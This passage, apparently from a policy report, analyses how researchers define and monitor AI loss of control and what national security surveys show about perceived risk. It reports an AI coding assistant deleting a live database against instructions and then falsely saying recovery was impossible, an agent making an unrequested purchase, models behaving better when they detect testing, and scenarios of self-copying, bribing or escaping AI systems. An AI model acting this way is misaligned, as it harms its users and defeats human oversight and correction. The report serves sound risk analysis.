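One possible defence of the sales is that the controls don't work. If they only make Chinese companies more efficient, selling the chips gives up little advantage. Abiri argues that Chinese engineers learned to do more with less because of the controls. DeepSeek used H800 chips and spent about $6 million to train a model comparable to one of OpenAI's, while its American competitors spent around $100 million. DeepSeek's full development costs were probably much higher. The German broadcaster DW similarly reports that the controls pushed Chinese companies towards open models built on "good enough" technology.

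More recent evidence suggests that export controls do hold Chinese developers back. Ahmed lists them, alongside a crackdown on distillation, among the reasons why Chinese developers may fall further behind. A shortage of chips can force engineers to become more efficient and still limit what they can build, and Chinese developers have stayed several months behind despite DeepSeek's ingenuity.

A more plausible explanation is that Washington is competing for the global market, the third of Jackson's five races. Chip sales to China bring in money for American research and may keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. They make much less sense in a race to AGI, because the same chips would help China catch up. The administration may have weighed the two races and chosen the market, or its departments may have different goals. Either way, it has been willing to trade away part of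 the American lead.

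## How security analysts define loss of control and watch for it

No large-scale loss of control over AI has happened, so governments have no past cases to study. By contrast, a government can count the chips it lets companies sell to China and test how far behind Chinese models are. An agency that wants to add loss of control to its list of threats, alongside terrorism and hurricanes, first has to decide which events would qualify, which signs might precede them and who should act on those signs. Since the middle of 2025, several research groups outside government have tried to answer these questions.

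### Three degrees of lost control

Whether people have already lost control of AI depends on which of two widely supported definitions is used. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this covers a model that cheats on a test. Under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, control is lost only when a system is operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control".

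In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research tried to resolve the disagreement by looking at what researchers describe when they write about the danger. They read 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate what the outcome would cost. They then distinguished three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can easily contain it. OpenAI's Operator agent, for example, once bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.
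- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage. People can stop it, but only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios are of this kind.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would. The other four scenarios belong here.

Stix and colleagues don't count deviation as loss of control. They would probably classify the runaway invoice agent from the start of this report as deviation, even though its owner could not stop it for a weekend.

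They place scenarios on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm and to halt whatever it has already set off. They compare this to falling dominoes, where persistence covers how hard it is to stop the cascade but excludes the work of standing the fallen dominoes up again.

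They took their threshold for a national concern from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, a 2011 exercise in which the Department of Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and others identified the incidents that most threatened the United States. A cyberattack on data qualified if it cost at least $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion today. Anything below that threshold is a deviation. Using the same threshold lets officials compare an AI incident with other emergencies they already plan for.

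### Putting a price on two scenarios

Stix and colleagues convert each scenario's cost in dollars into a score, where $1 scores 0 and $550 trillion scores 100:

score = 100 × log(cost) / log(550 trillion).

The national threshold is 62. In one scenario just above it, from a 2022 paper by Shah and colleagues, an AI system hacks into other computers to run copies of itself. The copies steal billions of dollars and use the money to bribe people to approve the system's work. Anyone who tries to stop them is harassed online and has their bank account emptied. Stix and colleagues estimate the cost at $3 billion, which gives the scenario a score of 64.

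In another scenario, an email assistant gradually makes people more anxious about writing to one another and quicker to take offence. Stix and colleagues assume that it causes anxiety disorders in an extra 1% of American adults, which would cost about $6.3 billion a year in medical care. They give the scenario a score of 66.

The email assistant scores higher than the self-copying hacker on both persistence and severity because Stix and colleagues use the same dollar figure for both axes, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Every scenario therefore falls on the diagonal, and the chart effectively has only one dimension. Yet the assistant's makers could switch it off once they noticed the problem, while the hacker runs on other people's machines and resists attempts to stop it.

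This flaw matters for an agency that wants early warning. A system that nobody can shut down but that has so far done little damage would count as a deviation. Stix and colleagues do recognise that loss of control can develop gradually without people noticing, and that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine". A separate measure of persistence would help to identify those deviations.

The estimates for bigger disasters are even rougher. In a scenario called CyberChain Reaction, a security AI locks administrators out of American hospitals, ports and banks. Stix and colleagues estimated the damage by imagining that Hurricane Sandy or Hurricane Maria had hit the whole country, which gave a range of $1.3 trillion to $25.4 trillion and a midpoint of $13.3 trillion. Unlike a hurricane, though, the AI in this scenario survives in backups and resists removal. They put the cost of human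 extinction at $543.5 trillion, based partly on an estimate that values a life at $50,000, while American regulators commonly use more than $10 million. These figures make extinction only about 41 times as costly as the midpoint estimate for CyberChain Reaction.

The choice of threshold is also debatable. The 2011 assessment set a lower one, $100 million, for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. An AI system that blacks out a city resembles those attacks more than an attack on data. Using the lower figure, adjusted for inflation, would reduce the threshold from 62 to 55. A catastrophe would count as a national event under either threshold, but the choice could decide whether a medium-sized blackout does.

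Strict loss of control is more clearly relevant to the argument about racing. One country could cause such a disaster and every country would suffer from it, so Stix and colleagues conclude that each country has a self-interest in preventing others from causing one. On this view, American officials should care how carefully China develops AI as well as how fast.

### Indications and warning

Indications and warning is an intelligence method for listing and monitoring observable signs of a coming threat. American analysts developed it after the Second World War to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapt it to loss of control in their February 2026 report.

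The method starts with a scenario, the event that analysts want to be warned about. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use a general one, loss of control itself, rather than a particular chain of events. Analysts then choose indicators, which are signs to watch for. When evidence shows that one of these signs has actually appeared, they have an indication. The report proposes seven indicators:

- **Scheming:** covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply.
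- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable people, or working with other AI systems, to get around human control.
- **Deception:** systematically creating false beliefs, by misstating or leaving out important facts.
- **Self-preserving behaviour:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining money, access or computing power without permission.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation, like the agent that ignored the coin.
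- **Model and behaviour drift:** gradually becoming less aligned during use.

The next step is collection, or gathering evidence. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues used published experiments, incident reports, interviews and four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers. They concluded that all seven had already appeared, in experiments, academic research or real use. One experiment suggested that even if only 2% of users are easy to manipulate, a model can learn to target them and behave well with everyone else, which makes the problem hard to find in testing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues therefore want models monitored continuously after release as well as tested before it.

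The biggest difference between AI and the threats the method was designed for is how analysts can collect evidence. The US military defines an indicator in terms of an adversary's intentions or capabilities, and intelligence agencies can spy on an adversary. But the AI system being watched may be an American company's product, and the company holds most of the evidence. To get that evidence, the government needs either the company's cooperation or a law that compels the company to share it.

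Thresholds come next. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a scale modelled on systems such as Britain's terrorism threat levels:

| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | Normal operation, with no indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Several studies that point to the same indicator, or isolated incidents in real use |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across several real incidents, or two indicators together |
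| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and harm is widespread |

They take no position on which level the world had reached when they wrote.

### From a false report to a decision

One of their cases shows how the method might work in practice. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database during a freeze, after its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. It then generated more than 4,000 fictitious user records. When the user asked about recovery, the assistant falsely said that it could not restore the database, which delayed the repair.

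The indicator here is deception, and the assistant's false statement that recovery was impossible is a possible indication, depending on how analysts interpret it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues believe the assistant was covering up its mistake to avoid correction, so they also count the case as self-preserving behaviour and scheming. But elsewhere in their report they cite research showing that language models guess when they are uncertain, because training rewards confident answers. The assistant may have just guessed wrong. An investigator would want to know whether it had information showing that recovery was possible, and whether it gives the same answer when it has nothing to hide.

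The level is unclear too. As an isolated incident in real use, the database deletion belongs at level 2, a medium concern. But if the report's interpretation is right, the case also combines three indicators, involves concealment and caused measurable harm. Those are three of the four main signs of level 4, one step below an emergency. The report doesn't make clear whether level 4 requires all four signs or just one.

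Someone then has to receive the warning and act on it. In Britain, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre sets the national terrorism threat level. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues address policymakers and the AI industry in general, but don't say who would set the AI level or what anyone must do when it changes. At level 2, the company might reasonably stop its assistant from changing live data without a person's approval, and warn other customers. At level 4, a government might want to suspend the model everywhere, a response so different that the choice of level should not depend on how someone reads the punctuation.

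*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, a March 2025 proposal, would fill part of this gap. It recommends that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, defined as anything that weakens a claim in the developer's national security case for the system. If the developer had claimed that its assistant reports its own errors honestly, the false statement would qualify, regardless of the database's value. The agency could then investigate, coordinate emergency containment if necessary and require better security.

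### What a five percent chance would justify

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that even a 5% probability of the worst case should compel decision-makers to make loss of control a security priority. They don't derive the figure or say what period it covers. (Later evidence of what officials themselves believe includes the survey in DiMolfetta's *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans...* (2026).)

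Their conclusion is easy to accept if the worst case is extinction. Using Apollo's low estimate of $543.5 trillion for the cost of extinction, a 5% chance has an expected cost of $27 trillion, about a quarter of the world's annual output. But a 0.1% chance would still have an expected cost of more than $500 billion, so the argument depends almost entirely on the size of the disaster, and 5% is not a special threshold.

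Security officials have reasoned like this before. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said in November 2001 that even a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon called for the same response as a certainty. This rule can justify almost anything, and it fails when two possible disasters call for opposite responses. Someone who sees a 5% chance that China will gain a decisive advantage could use the same rule to demand faster AI development.

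As with premise 4, the value of a measure depends on how much it would change the odds. A testing rule that lowered the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.9% would still be worth about $540 billion at Apollo's price. That is probably a bargain unless the rule also made a rival's victory noticeably more likely. A 5% risk is therefore a good reason to study and prepare for loss of control, but it doesn't by itself show that a country should slow down.

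### What governments lack

In the July 2025 RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues examined emergency planning and found gaps at every stage of a response. Experts didn't agree on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control or on the best warning signs. Detection relied mainly on the developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks. Nobody had set clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

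Containment might also fail. Somani and colleagues write that firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough against an advanced AI system, particularly if it has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. They recommend a shared definition of loss of control, regular drills at AI companies, protection for whistleblowers and better tracking of computing power. They also want governments to consider requiring companies to report dangerous incidents.

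That November, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report by Egan, Michaels and Withers on the federal government's readiness for AI risks, including loss of control. They found that the government fell short in its awareness of what new AI systems can do, its ability to change policy quickly, and its capacity to respond to an incident. They blame this partly on private ownership of the technology. Private companies own almost 94% of American computing power and employ most of the experts, but have neither the security expertise nor the commercial incentive to manage risks to the whole country.

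Egan and colleagues would make CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, the lead agency for AI risks and fund it adequately. The White House science office and the National Security Council would jointly run a working group to coordinate the other agencies and report regularly to Congress. Their other proposals include contingency plans, joint exercises with companies, reviews after each incident, and talks on incident response with other countries, including adversaries. They also want a plan for mandatory testing and disclosure ready in case companies don't share enough voluntarily.

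CNAS's report matters to the race argument because it supports the goal of the United States winning. It treats an AI disaster as a threat to American leadership, noting that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear energy for decades. It calls risk management "not a brake on progress but a prerequisite for it". This gives supporters of speed a reason to prepare for loss of control without accepting that AI development should slow down.

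The nuclear comparison does not extend to strict loss of control. After Three Mile Island, engineers could study what had gone wrong and regulators could tighten the rules. Such reviews and response plans are valuable for deviations and for much of what Apollo calls bounded loss of control, but they are useless after strict loss of control. A country that took the strict kind seriously would therefore have to rely on preventing it.

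### Playing out a crisis

The most detailed public exercise on loss of control is RAND's *Infinite Potential*. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, the players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials that advises the president in a crisis. The 50 participants included 17 current or former officials, some of them former deputy secretaries, and 33 analysts. Only the final session had a group made up entirely of officials.

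In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, intelligence confirmed that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread around the world and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

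The players' advice depended above all on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They saw that they could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it.

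This makes a wrong guess in the first few days very dangerous, and American officials who already see AI as a contest with China might well suspect China first. The players in the exercise also avoided the hardest part, because the organisers told them the answer in the second turn, while a real government might still be arguing about it a week later.

Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The players found they lacked most of the other tools they wanted, including a quick way to analyse an AI model, a plan for shutting down selected machines without shutting down everything, and a reliable way to strike back at the agents. Their ideas for striking back ranged from cutting off a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four groups said it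 would help to have a back channel to China about rogue AI before a crisis began.

In every session, some players also wanted to keep developing AI during the crisis because they expected to need it to defend against AI-enabled attacks. Even after seeing AI escape control, officials might not conclude that their country should stop building it.

RAND has since used the same format widely. By October 2025, according to Girven, it had run 52 sessions using nine crisis scenarios. The sessions show what experienced people would look for and argue about, but not how likely any scenario is.

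The Institute for Security and Technology held a smaller exercise in Washington on 8 April 2025, described in its report *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). Participants played the CIA, the State Department, China and others. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier developer and later learned that China might have achieved AGI, so they faced both dangers in premise 4 at once. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a day of scenario planning that spring. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, the resulting report, urged governments to start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately.

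European officials had similar trouble with AI misuse, an easier problem than loss of control. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis and spent time debating whether they were in one. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model.

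In the story, the officials' government had publicly backed and funded that developer, so acting against the developer would have meant admitting a mistake and damaging a strategic asset. A government that had tied its national standing to winning an AI race would be reluctant for the same reasons, and would have more to lose.

### Warnings without a base rate

Analysts have no base rate for loss of control, so they can't estimate its likelihood the way insurers estimate the likelihood of hurricanes. This does not rule out a warning system, since Cold War analysts watched for a nuclear war that had never happened. But they knew what a missile was, how long it took to prepare one and what it could do. With AI, nobody knows which behaviour would precede a serious loss of control, or whether today's systems are similar enough to future ones to be a useful guide.

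An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose 1% of advanced AI systems are dangerous, and 90% of dangerous systems give false reports about their work. If 30% of harmless systems also give false reports because they guess, a false report raises the chance that a system is dangerous from 1% to only about 3%. If only 1% of harmless systems give false reports, the chance rises to about 48%. Analysts don't know any of these numbers for real systems.

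Some of the signs that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collect are probably common in harmless systems. For example, they count insecure code as a form of goal misgeneralisation, after a study found vulnerabilities in about 12% of AI-generated files. Human programmers write insecure code too, and an agency that treated every such flaw as a warning would soon stop paying attention to the warnings.

Good behaviour in tests is also hard to interpret. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models behaved covertly less often when they detected that they were being tested. A system may therefore pass because it is safe or because it detected the test, and a pass is less reassuring for more capable systems.

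Clear signs of loss of control may come too late. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the systems may already be widely used by level 4, and that AI can act faster than people can respond. They add that loss of control could happen in ways nobody has foreseen, which the list of indicators would not cover. The systems that broke their limits in the summer of 2026 at least left evidence that people could investigate.

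Governments can plan for an AI crisis without being able to forecast one. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) point out that American leaders could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but failed to plan for the worst results. They want the US government to prepare for an AI crisis whether or not officials believe the boldest predictions. Participants in a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026), including members of Congress Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, similarly agreed that uncertain timelines don't remove the risks.

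Stix and colleagues suggest starting with where people use an AI system, what it can reach and what it has permission to change. An agency can check these without predicting what the system will do. It could find out which power companies and military units let AI act without a person's approval, and ask whether the AI needs that freedom. This would show how much damage a system could do, though not how likely that damage is. The agency would need to update its findings regularly, because Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic competition to push AI into more critical work with wider permissions.

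## What American national security practitioners say in surveys

Agencies are unlikely to watch for loss of control of AI unless their officials believe it could happen. Researchers had often surveyed AI scientists and technology leaders about this risk, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues knew of no earlier public data on the national security community's views. In September 2026 they published answers from 111 national security practitioners surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST).

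The survey is the most direct evidence so far on whether national security practitioners count losing control of AI as a harm to the national interest. It is small, some of its questions are vague, and IST's publicity overstated several of the results.

### Who answered

IST sent 350 invitations and collected responses between 30 April and 15 July 2026. It found people through its professional networks and suggestions from earlier participants. The survey had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes, and IST offered $150 to everyone who finished. Sixteen people answered in an interview and the rest online.

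Of the 111 respondents, 87% serve or have served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Nearly half of this group had worked in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department, a third in White House offices and 21% in the intelligence agencies. They include former under secretaries and retired generals. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who co-wrote the survey report, said her organisation had previously found such people very difficult to reach (quoted in Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

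Tkeshelashvili and colleagues overstate the breadth of the sample when they call it a cross-section of the national security establishment. More than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 55% gave technology or technology policy as their main expertise. People who seldom think about AI, such as an infantry colonel or a Russia analyst, were probably not invited.

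### What they fear most

When IST asked for the three greatest threats from AI to American national security, 72% of respondents included adversarial misuse, such as an enemy using AI to make biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came next, at 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and humans gradually ceding agency to AI tied for third, at 39% each.

Nearly twice as many respondents worried about what an enemy might do with AI as about ceding agency, a gradual loss of control in which AI takes over human decisions. One respondent worried that people would not fully understand what they had handed over to AI, or which human skills had withered as a result.

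This ranking of concerns for the country as a whole puts adversaries first, which fits the race argument. The order changed when IST asked about bringing AI into the armed forces. Practitioners then worried most about AI that speeds up operations beyond commanders' ability to control them, followed by lethal systems that act without human authorisation. The fear that an adversary's AI would erode American technological superiority came third.

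IST showed everyone the options in the same order, and people tend to favour options near the top of a list, so small differences in these rankings mean little. The 21-point lead for misuse is probably too large for option order to explain.

### The chance that AI escapes control

IST asked respondents how likely it was that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% of respondents put it at 10% or higher. Respondents were deeply divided. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and responses overall clustered towards the high and low ends, with relatively few near the median.

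The median respondent saw a one-in-three chance of the scenario occurring within 10 years. In its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), IST instead wrote that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years", which would mean that a third of respondents thought it would happen. According to Mauro, Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, which might describe the quarter of respondents with the highest estimates. The headline of DiMolfetta's story, that dozens of officials saw at least a 10% chance, was closer to the data.

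It is also unclear what respondents thought they were estimating, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues neither define "outside human control" nor reprint the questionnaire. The press release adds "with no way to regain it", which would bring the question close to the strict definition of loss of control, but the numbered finding omits those words. Without them, a respondent could reasonably have counted an agent that ignored its instructions for a few hours.

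Other answers suggest that many respondents were thinking of something milder than a permanent loss of control. The median forecast for superintelligence was 2038, after the ten-year period ended, so respondents apparently didn't think AI had to be superintelligent to escape control.

They were also much less worried about outright catastrophe. IST asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most respondents put it below 5%, though 26% put it at 10% or more. A majority put the chance of AI driving humanity extinct within 50 years below 1%. The median estimates were 33% for losing control and below 5% for a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people. These medians roughly imply that at most about 15% of losses of control would lead to such a catastrophe, even if every such catastrophe came from lost control.

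Within weeks of the survey's close, several frontier models got past their limits, which counts as being "outside human control" if that phrase includes brief escapes.

Respondents' median best guess for AGI was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035, although twenty of them said it would never lead to superintelligence. While 39% were confident that reliable warning signs would come before AGI, another 39% were sceptical. Several wrote that nobody had a framework for acting on such signs anyway.

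Some respondents evidently struggled with the forecasting. For each forecast about AGI and superintelligence, IST asked for an early date, a best guess and a late date. Seventeen people gave dates in an impossible order, such as an early date that fell after their best guess, and two more had apparently swapped the early and late dates. IST could catch these mistakes because the three dates have to be in chronological order, but it had no similar way to check a single probability like the 33%.

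### How much risk AI leadership is worth

The most important question for the race argument was how large a chance of catastrophe society should tolerate to gain the economic and strategic advantages of leading in AI. In their foreword, Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, compare it with Arthur Compton's decision about how much risk to accept with the first atomic bomb. They wanted to know whether national security practitioners had a similar limit for AI.

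The practitioners disagree about how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. The largest group, 35%, would accept only a chance below 1%. Another 26% would accept a chance of 5% or more, including 12% who would accept 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a figure.

These limits imply roughly how much respondents value AI leadership relative to avoiding a catastrophe. Someone who would accept at most a 1% chance of catastrophe to secure leadership values it about a hundredth as much as avoiding the catastrophe. Suppose a testing rule lowers the chance of American leadership by five percentage points. By that person's standard, the rule is worth having if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.05 percentage points. For someone with a limit of 20%, it would have to cut the chance by more than one point. Probably few respondents made this calculation, and some may have thought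 that losing the lead would itself make a catastrophe more likely. But because their limits differ, two practitioners could agree on every fact about a safety rule and still disagree about whether to adopt it.

IST then compared each person's limit with that person's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050. The survey's most prominent result was that 61% put the risk at or above the level they would accept.

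Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions. Of those, 25 (45%) put their estimate in a higher range than their limit, nine (16%) put both in the same range, and 22 (39%) put their estimate in a lower range. The first two groups make up the 61%, which is about 34 of the 111 respondents. Reiner and Shanahan nevertheless call them "a majority of respondents", and the IST press release calls them "a majority of national security experts". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also write in the survey report that most believe the risk already exceeds their own limit, but even among the 56, only 45% put it higher.

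The nine people in the middle are hard to classify because respondents picked ranges rather than exact figures. Someone who saw a 1% chance of catastrophe and would accept 4% could have ticked the same box for both questions. IST would count that person as "at or above" their limit, even though the risk they saw was well below it.

Nobody knows how the other 55 respondents' estimates of the risk would have compared with their limits. The share who put the risk at or above their limit would fall from 61% to 31% if all 55 had put it below, and rise to 80% if none had. Even a random sample of 56 people would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true share could be less than half. The data support the more modest conclusion that practitioners who were willing to give both numbers were split fairly evenly on whether the risk was more than AI leadership could justify.

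These questions also covered any catastrophe caused by AI, whether terrorists used it to design a plague or a system escaped control. Tkeshelashvili told the launch audience that the result concerned humans losing control, but the numbered findings don't separate the two dangers. A respondent who mainly feared a Chinese biological weapon could see the risk as unacceptable and want the United States to speed up.

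A respondent who feared loss of control might still not want to slow down. Suppose this person sees a 10% chance of catastrophe, would accept only 1%, and believes that China would build the same dangerous systems if the United States paused. A pause would then leave the risk at 10% and give up the lead. IST asked how high the risk was, but premise 4 depends on how much restraint would change that risk.

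### Speed, safety and the kind of AI to build

IST also asked directly about the balance between speed and safety. The most common answer was a balanced approach, chosen by 38%, while 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as a slight skew towards caution, but the difference is only three or four people. Strong views leaned more clearly towards safety, which 12% strongly prioritised. Only 2%, or about two of the 111 respondents, strongly prioritised speed, the position closest to Dodge and Hochberg's advice to go as quickly as possible.

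A more surprising result came from a question about which kinds of AI system developers should prioritise:

| | Narrow purpose | General purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Low autonomy** | 22% | 28% |
| **High autonomy** | 28% | 10% |

The least popular choice was a system that is both general and highly autonomous. AGI as most frontier developers imagine it, able to do almost any job without supervision, fits that description. This is awkward for anyone who cites national security as the reason to race towards AGI, because it suggests that many practitioners want the United States to lead in AI but don't want AGI. They might answer differently if they thought China was about to build it.

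Respondents accepted limits on how the military uses AI. Nearly all (96%) said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 70% would forbid AI from independently starting military actions that could lead to escalation between states. A majority also supported arms control for AI-enabled weapons. Limits on use conflict less with a race than limits on development do, because a country can build a powerful system quickly and still not give it control of missiles.

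Asked about ways to reduce catastrophic risk, 74% of practitioners gave model testing and evaluation one of the two highest ratings, and 69% did so for technical safeguards. (A summary in the same report gives 79% and 74%.) International coordination was rated lowest. Practitioners therefore had the most faith in measures that a country can take alone, some of which would delay it by only weeks, and the least in the cooperation that a long mutual pause would require.

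More than half of respondents (54%) thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and only 7% thought AI would reduce it. Some of those who chose "other" said the effect would depend on which country was ahead.

Some respondents also used the written comments to argue about racing. One complained that leaders had "focused too much on the risk" and held back innovation. Others wanted to move resources into arms control, even if that meant giving up some capability. Respondents often hoped that AI would help prevent a war, and one called prevention "orders of magnitude cheaper than fighting one". A vocal minority thought the real advantage lay in American primacy. Others rejected the terms of the debate, including one who did not consider AGI or superintelligence useful concepts for making policy.

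### Whether operators could regain control

IST asked only the 42 people who chose to answer its cybersecurity section how confident they were that operators could regain control of an AI system that had gone beyond its intended scope in cyberspace.

None of them was highly confident, and 28% were somewhat confident. Another 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The most common answer, from 48%, was that it "depends entirely on implementation". (These figures add up to slightly more than 100%.)

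Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the 48% and the 26% in their discussion of the main findings as evidence that respondents lacked confidence, but they do not mention there that the question went to a small group. The 26% is about 11 people. The 48% were declining to generalise more than expressing a lack of confidence, which is sensible because operators can stop an agent with one account on a closed network much more easily than one that can rent servers and copy itself onto them.

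The press release treats another result from this group similarly. IST wrote that 93% favoured mandatory regulations to reduce cybersecurity risks from AI, and later described a strong consensus for mandatory regulation. In the numbered finding, 93% favoured some kind of regulatory standard. That total comprises 36% who favoured a mixture of federal and sector-specific rules, 31% who favoured sector-specific standards alone, and 26% who favoured mandatory federal requirements across all sectors.

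### Self-selection and funding

About two-thirds of the people IST invited did not complete the 40-minute survey. People who think AI risk is overblown had less reason to complete it, so the results probably overstate how worried the wider community is.

Some findings would hold even under a severe bias of this kind. About 97 respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. If all 239 missing invitees had given a lower figure, those 97 would still make up 28% of everyone IST approached, which is far below the published 87% but too large a share to call a fringe. The results on speed and safety are more fragile, because the two sides are so close that a few dozen extra answers could reverse the outcome.

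The Future of Life Institute funded the survey and partnered with IST on the project. It had also published the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Hamza Chaudhry, who leads the institute's work on AI and national security, said the results should be a wake-up call for policymakers. Under IST's rules, supporters do not determine IST's conclusions. Two of the report's four authors work for the Forecasting Research Institute.

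Several results are inconvenient for a funder that wants to prohibit superintelligence. Misuse ranked far above ceding agency, most respondents thought extinction very unlikely, and the largest group wanted to balance speed and safety. The funder's interests could still have influenced which questions IST asked, and outsiders cannot judge the wording without the full questionnaire. The clearest exaggerations are in the press release, the foreword and the launch remarks, so the numbered findings are more trustworthy.

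IST has published only aggregate figures, which don't show whether the respondents who expect AI to escape control are the same ones who want to put safety ahead of speed. That comparison would be the most useful for assessing the race argument. If they aren't the same people, many practitioners must see loss of control as a danger that slowing down would not reduce. IST has invited other researchers to help analyse the data. *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey* (Verma and Karlen, 2026) reports on a follow-up meeting to examine the results.

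### What foreign policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, opened a survey on the same day as IST. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. CFR recruited from its own members and from foreign policy institutes around the world, but 84% of those who gave a location were in North America. Only 12% worked for a national government, and 41% were 65 or older.

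CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, has no questions on how likely people are to lose control of AI or how much risk respondents would accept for leadership. The closest questions are about military AI. In one, respondents judged whether it made great-power conflict more or less likely. In another, they ranked four sources of escalation, including autonomous weapons that act without adequate human control and competitive pressure that leads to reckless deployment.

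Brandt and Segal conclude that respondents believed losing control of autonomous systems, along with other risks of military AI, made great-power conflict more likely. These experts seem to see loss of control as a national security problem, but they were thinking about weapons in a crisis, so their answers reveal little about whether they fear a misaligned superintelligence.

CFR's survey is more useful for assessing premise 1, that decisive power goes to whoever has advanced AI first. CFR asked how many actors would be able to build frontier AI by 2035. Of the respondents, 54% expected the ability to spread widely and 46% expected a few actors to keep it. Those aged 35 to 49 were much more likely to expect concentration (61%) than those aged 65 and over (32%). If the older group is right, the winner of an AI race would not keep a monopoly for long, though it might still be able to do a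 lot with a brief one.

CFR's summary also goes further than its data. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, write that more than 70% of respondents called a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change. But CFR had asked how various events would affect AI governance if they happened within three years. More than 70% thought a serious accident would make governance more coherent, which is a judgement about an accident's effect, not its likelihood. If they are right, governments may agree on common rules only after a serious accident, which would be too late if people had permanently lost control of AI.

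### What AI experts expect

A third survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 AI risk experts in 37 countries about 24 risks. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland led the study. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers, and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

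They did this for two scenarios. In the first, governments and companies carry on as they are. In the second, they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The average chances of catastrophe for the three risks closest to the race argument were:

| Risk | Carrying on as now | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
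| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |

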